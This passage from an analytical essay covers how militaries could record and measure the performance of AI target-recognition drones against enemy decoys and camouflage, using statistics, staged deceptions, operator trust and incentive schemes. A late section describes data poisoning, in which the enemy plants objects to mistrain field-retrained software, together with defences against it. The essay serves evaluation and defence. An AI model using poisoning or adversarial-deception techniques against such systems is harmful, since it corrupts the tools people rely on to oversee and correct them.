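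To find this pattern, analysts would have needed the software version and the hours since the last restart for every engagement, as well as a record of hits and misses. AI systems require more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, calls for the exact model and system version, along with runtime settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. A target recogniser's record also needs the detection threshold, camera type, distance, light and weather.

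Software versions matter because an army can update all its systems overnight. North Vietnamese batteries changed their methods at different times, so an analyst could in principle compare those that had changed with the rest. If every drone receives new software on 1 May, analysts can only compare April with May, and the results of any other change in May, including a change in the enemy's camouflage, will look like an effect of the update.

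Releasing the update in stages restores a control group. For four weeks, a random half of the units gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. Some units may miss out on an improvement for a month, but the army does not yet know whether the new version is better. The Department of Defense manual already calls for testers to support ways of reverting to an earlier version if a fielded system performs badly. In air traffic control, changes often go through several weeks of simulation before anyone uses them, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

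Engineers can also run both versions on the same saved video. Suppose the footage shows 200 real vehicles, and the old version finds 120 while the new one finds 140. Both find 110 of them, the old version alone finds 10, and the new one alone finds 30. If the versions were equally good, a split of the 40 disagreements at least this uneven would occur about two times in a thousand. If each version were tested on different vehicles, analysts would need about 350 per version to detect the same difference reliably. But saved video can't show how a drone would have flown under the new software, or how the enemy would have responded.

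### How many cases are enough

Fair comparisons still fail if there are too few cases. The usual standard is to collect enough that a real change of a given size would show up 80 percent of the time (the power), while chance alone would produce a false finding only 5 percent of the time (the significance level). If a rate changes from p₁ to p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

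n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²,

where 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | about 20 |
| 60% to 40% | about 95 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 5% to 2.5% | about 900 |

The second and fourth rows both show large effects, one cutting a rate by a third and the other by half. The rarer event needs almost ten times as many cases because most cases contain no event.

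In the worked example, 100 vehicles a month are plenty to establish that the share engaged fell from 60 to 20 percent. The fall in decoys engaged, from 10 to 5, is much less certain. A difference that large would appear about one time in five even if nothing had changed.

Waiting for more cases is risky because the enemy keeps adapting. A unit that can verify ten suitable vehicles a week needs almost ten weeks to fill a group of 95. A collapse as steep as the Excalibur shell's would be detectable with about a dozen cases per group, but during a slower decline the enemy might introduce a new countermeasure before anyone had confirmed the old one.

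### When identical systems fail together

The sample sizes assume that each case is independent. Missiles in one salvo were not independent because they shared a radar and a crew. Drones with identical software violate the assumption on a much larger scale, because a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest under similar conditions.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of cases by

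1 + (m - 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each flight passes five vehicles and ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and the 95 cases become 285. If 20 drones fly past the same disguised truck in the same light and ρ is 0.9, the multiplier is about 18, so the 20 passes provide little more information than one.

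What counts as a case also depends on the question. Three hundred vehicles with the same new pattern, seen in varied places and weather, can show how well that pattern works against the current software. But analysts who want to know how the system would cope with the next new deception have to count patterns, and these vehicles provide only one, which is very little evidence.

Shared failures also make an average misleading. Suppose 100 drones each have an independent 5 percent chance of being deceived on a given day. About five will be deceived each day, and hardly ever more than 15. If instead all 100 share one weakness that the enemy exploits on 5 percent of days, the average is still 5 percent, but on most days none are deceived and on the rest all 100 are. A commander planning an attack needs to know which case applies to the force, so the record should give results by day and software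 version as well as the overall rate.

### Deceptions that nobody notices

When a vehicle's disguise succeeds, the operator sees an empty field and flies on, so the event never enters the record unless somebody finds the vehicle another way. As with the bombers that never returned in Wald's study, the analyst needs information from outside the record.

Part of the record can come from footage in which the system reported nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 such clips in a month, and analysts watch a random 500 and find a vehicle in six of them. That suggests about 120 missed vehicles that month, with a 95 percent range of about 44 to 260. The selection has to be random, because a unit that chose its own clips would probably send the interesting ones. People will overlook some disguises that fooled the software, so the estimate is a minimum.

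Staged deceptions help cover what the field record misses. The army hides some of its own vehicles under captured or copied enemy camouflage, sets out copies of enemy decoys, and sends its drones over them without telling the crews. The testers know what each object is, which is rarely certain in combat, so they can measure how often the AI is deceived and how often anyone notices.

For example, suppose 50 staged deceptions succeed against the system and the crews notice 20 of them, or 40 percent. If the same crews reported 12 real deceptions that month, the likely total is 12 / 0.40 = 30. With only 50 tests, the share noticed could be from 26 to 55 percent, so the total could be between about 22 and 45. Allowing for chance in the 12 reports would widen that range.

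The estimate holds only if staged deceptions are about as hard to notice as real ones. If testers copy decoys the army has already captured, the tests will leave out the enemy's newest and perhaps best work, and the estimate will be too low. Altering images in the video feed would be cheaper and safer than placing objects on the ground, but printed patterns often lose effect outdoors, so digital tests could make the estimate too high. Neither kind of test should use live weapons.

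Developers should not see the staged cases in advance. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from the developers. Testers should also add each new deception to the dataset once they have confirmed it.

### Operators who stop trusting the system

An enemy can also gain from deceptions that the operators notice. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 vehicles and the operators act on 90 percent of its alerts, so they engage 54. After a week of attacking inflatable tanks, they act on only half the alerts and engage 30. The detector still finds 60 vehicles, but the decoys have saved 24 of them from being engaged.

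Operators who lose more trust may switch the system off. If they then use it only for clear daylight targets, its measured performance could improve through shot selection. The record should therefore keep listing the objects that pass while the AI is off. It should also include the reason the AI was off, since a flat battery and a loss of confidence need different remedies.

Too much trust is harder to see. If overrides fall to zero while staged decoys still fool the system, the operators have probably stopped checking. Under the Department of Defense manual, evaluators should assess confidence between the user and the system, and the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They can measure both by staging deceptions.

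### Rewards for reporting success

Ukraine's ePoints scheme rewards confirmed hits with points that units can spend on new equipment. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one soldier complained that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and attack vehicles that others have already disabled. In a record that lists only weapons and hits, each repeat hit on a disabled vehicle would count as a success. Giving each vehicle one identification number and recording its condition before each attack prevents this.

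The scheme is also used to change what units attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." In the autumn of 2025, officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, according to The Washington Post. If drones then attacked more soldiers and fewer tanks, the hit rate of any AI guidance they used could change even if the software stayed the same. Analysts should therefore record the dates of such decisions along with the software versions.

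If crews earn points only for hits, they have no reason to admit that they destroyed an inflatable tank. An army could award a few points for each complete mission log, whatever the result, and more for a confirmed report of a new decoy. Ukraine already rewards units for another kind of information. It ranks reconnaissance units by verified detections more than 15 km deep, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* (2026), and those detections can lead to later strikes by other units.

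Air traffic controllers face less pressure to exaggerate, and their logs are a useful model. As *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes, they record AI errors even when no safety incident follows. A military equivalent would be a case where the software mistook a decoy for a tank and the operator caught the error in time. Although the error had no consequences, it shows that the decoy can fool the software.

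### Whether an army at war could keep the record

Ukraine's experience suggests that much of the recording can be done without relying on exhausted crews to fill in forms under fire. The country's battlefield software, DELTA, logged 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January, according to the Ministry of Defence in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and an AI platform automatically detects enemy objects in them. Early in 2026, a new module for recording drone missions replaced two paper forms.

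These strike totals fall short of the record described here because they count only confirmed hits, which can double just because crews fly twice as many drones. The mission module may also hold launches and misses. If it does, Ukraine has much of the data but would still need to add the objects the software ignored and evidence of what they were.

An army also does not have to verify every event. A random 1 percent of 200,000 events a month is 2,000, enough to fill two groups of 900 if all of them were suitable for the comparison. The crews' reports can be short. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that a first report ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide and leave detailed causes to later reports.

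Many attack drones are harder to record because they destroy themselves and any data on board. AI guidance often takes over because jamming has cut the radio link, so the pilot's recording may stop just as the software begins to steer. Most of the flights without footage will then be heavily jammed ones. A second drone filming from a distance can fill some gaps, and analysts can calculate a range for the hit rate even with the remaining gaps. If 100 guided flights include 40 known hits, 30 known misses and 30 with no footage, the hit rate lies between 40 and 70 percent.

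American practice shows that reporting is possible but hard to sustain. The armed forces once ran a programme for reporting suspected electronic attacks, including jamming and false navigation signals. In October 1992, according to *Operational Support (J3)*, a description of the military's radio spectrum services, a new programme took over the part that dealt with interference. Its instructions were to resolve each case at the lowest possible level of command. Resolving cases locally gets a radio working quickly, but if 20 units have the same trouble, a central office may never learn of it. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, has called for a review of whether the programme's later online version is effective and enforceable.

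Congress has begun to ask for something similar for AI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a security framework that covers adversarial tampering and incident reporting, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls it the first of its kind and notes that it would protect people who make disclosures, though other details are vague. That protection would encourage crews to report failures. But a programme that collects only incidents could not produce a failure rate, because it would not count the occasions when the system worked.

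### Whether the record would help the enemy

A complete record is also a list of the deceptions that work, so an enemy who stole it would know which to produce in quantity. Without it, he can see which of his vehicles survive, but he usually can't tell whether a disguised truck survived because a drone failed to recognize it or because no drone was nearby.

An army can reduce this risk by storing its event logs separately from the descriptions of the deceptions. Units log what happened and use a code number for the type of deception, and only a small central office can match the codes to descriptions. A captured laptop would then contain a list of events involving "pattern 14". Some risk remains, because the office still has to tell engineers and crews what pattern 14 looks like if the record is to help anyone repair the software.

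The enemy might also try to corrupt the record. If engineers retrain the software on field data, the enemy could plant objects designed to mistrain it, a tactic called data poisoning. Confirming what each object was before using it for training makes this much harder. Keeping some verified cases out of the training data also helps, because if the retrained version does worse on them than the old one did, it has probably learned something false.

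Publishing the record requires more caution than storing it. An enemy can learn whether its latest disguise is working even from a monthly total, and Ukraine's air force has already stopped publishing its daily interception figures. A government could publish a year late, when most of the deceptions in the record would be out of use, and show current figures only to auditors and legislators with security clearance. Outsiders would then have a sound account of the previous year but could not reliably judge who leads now.
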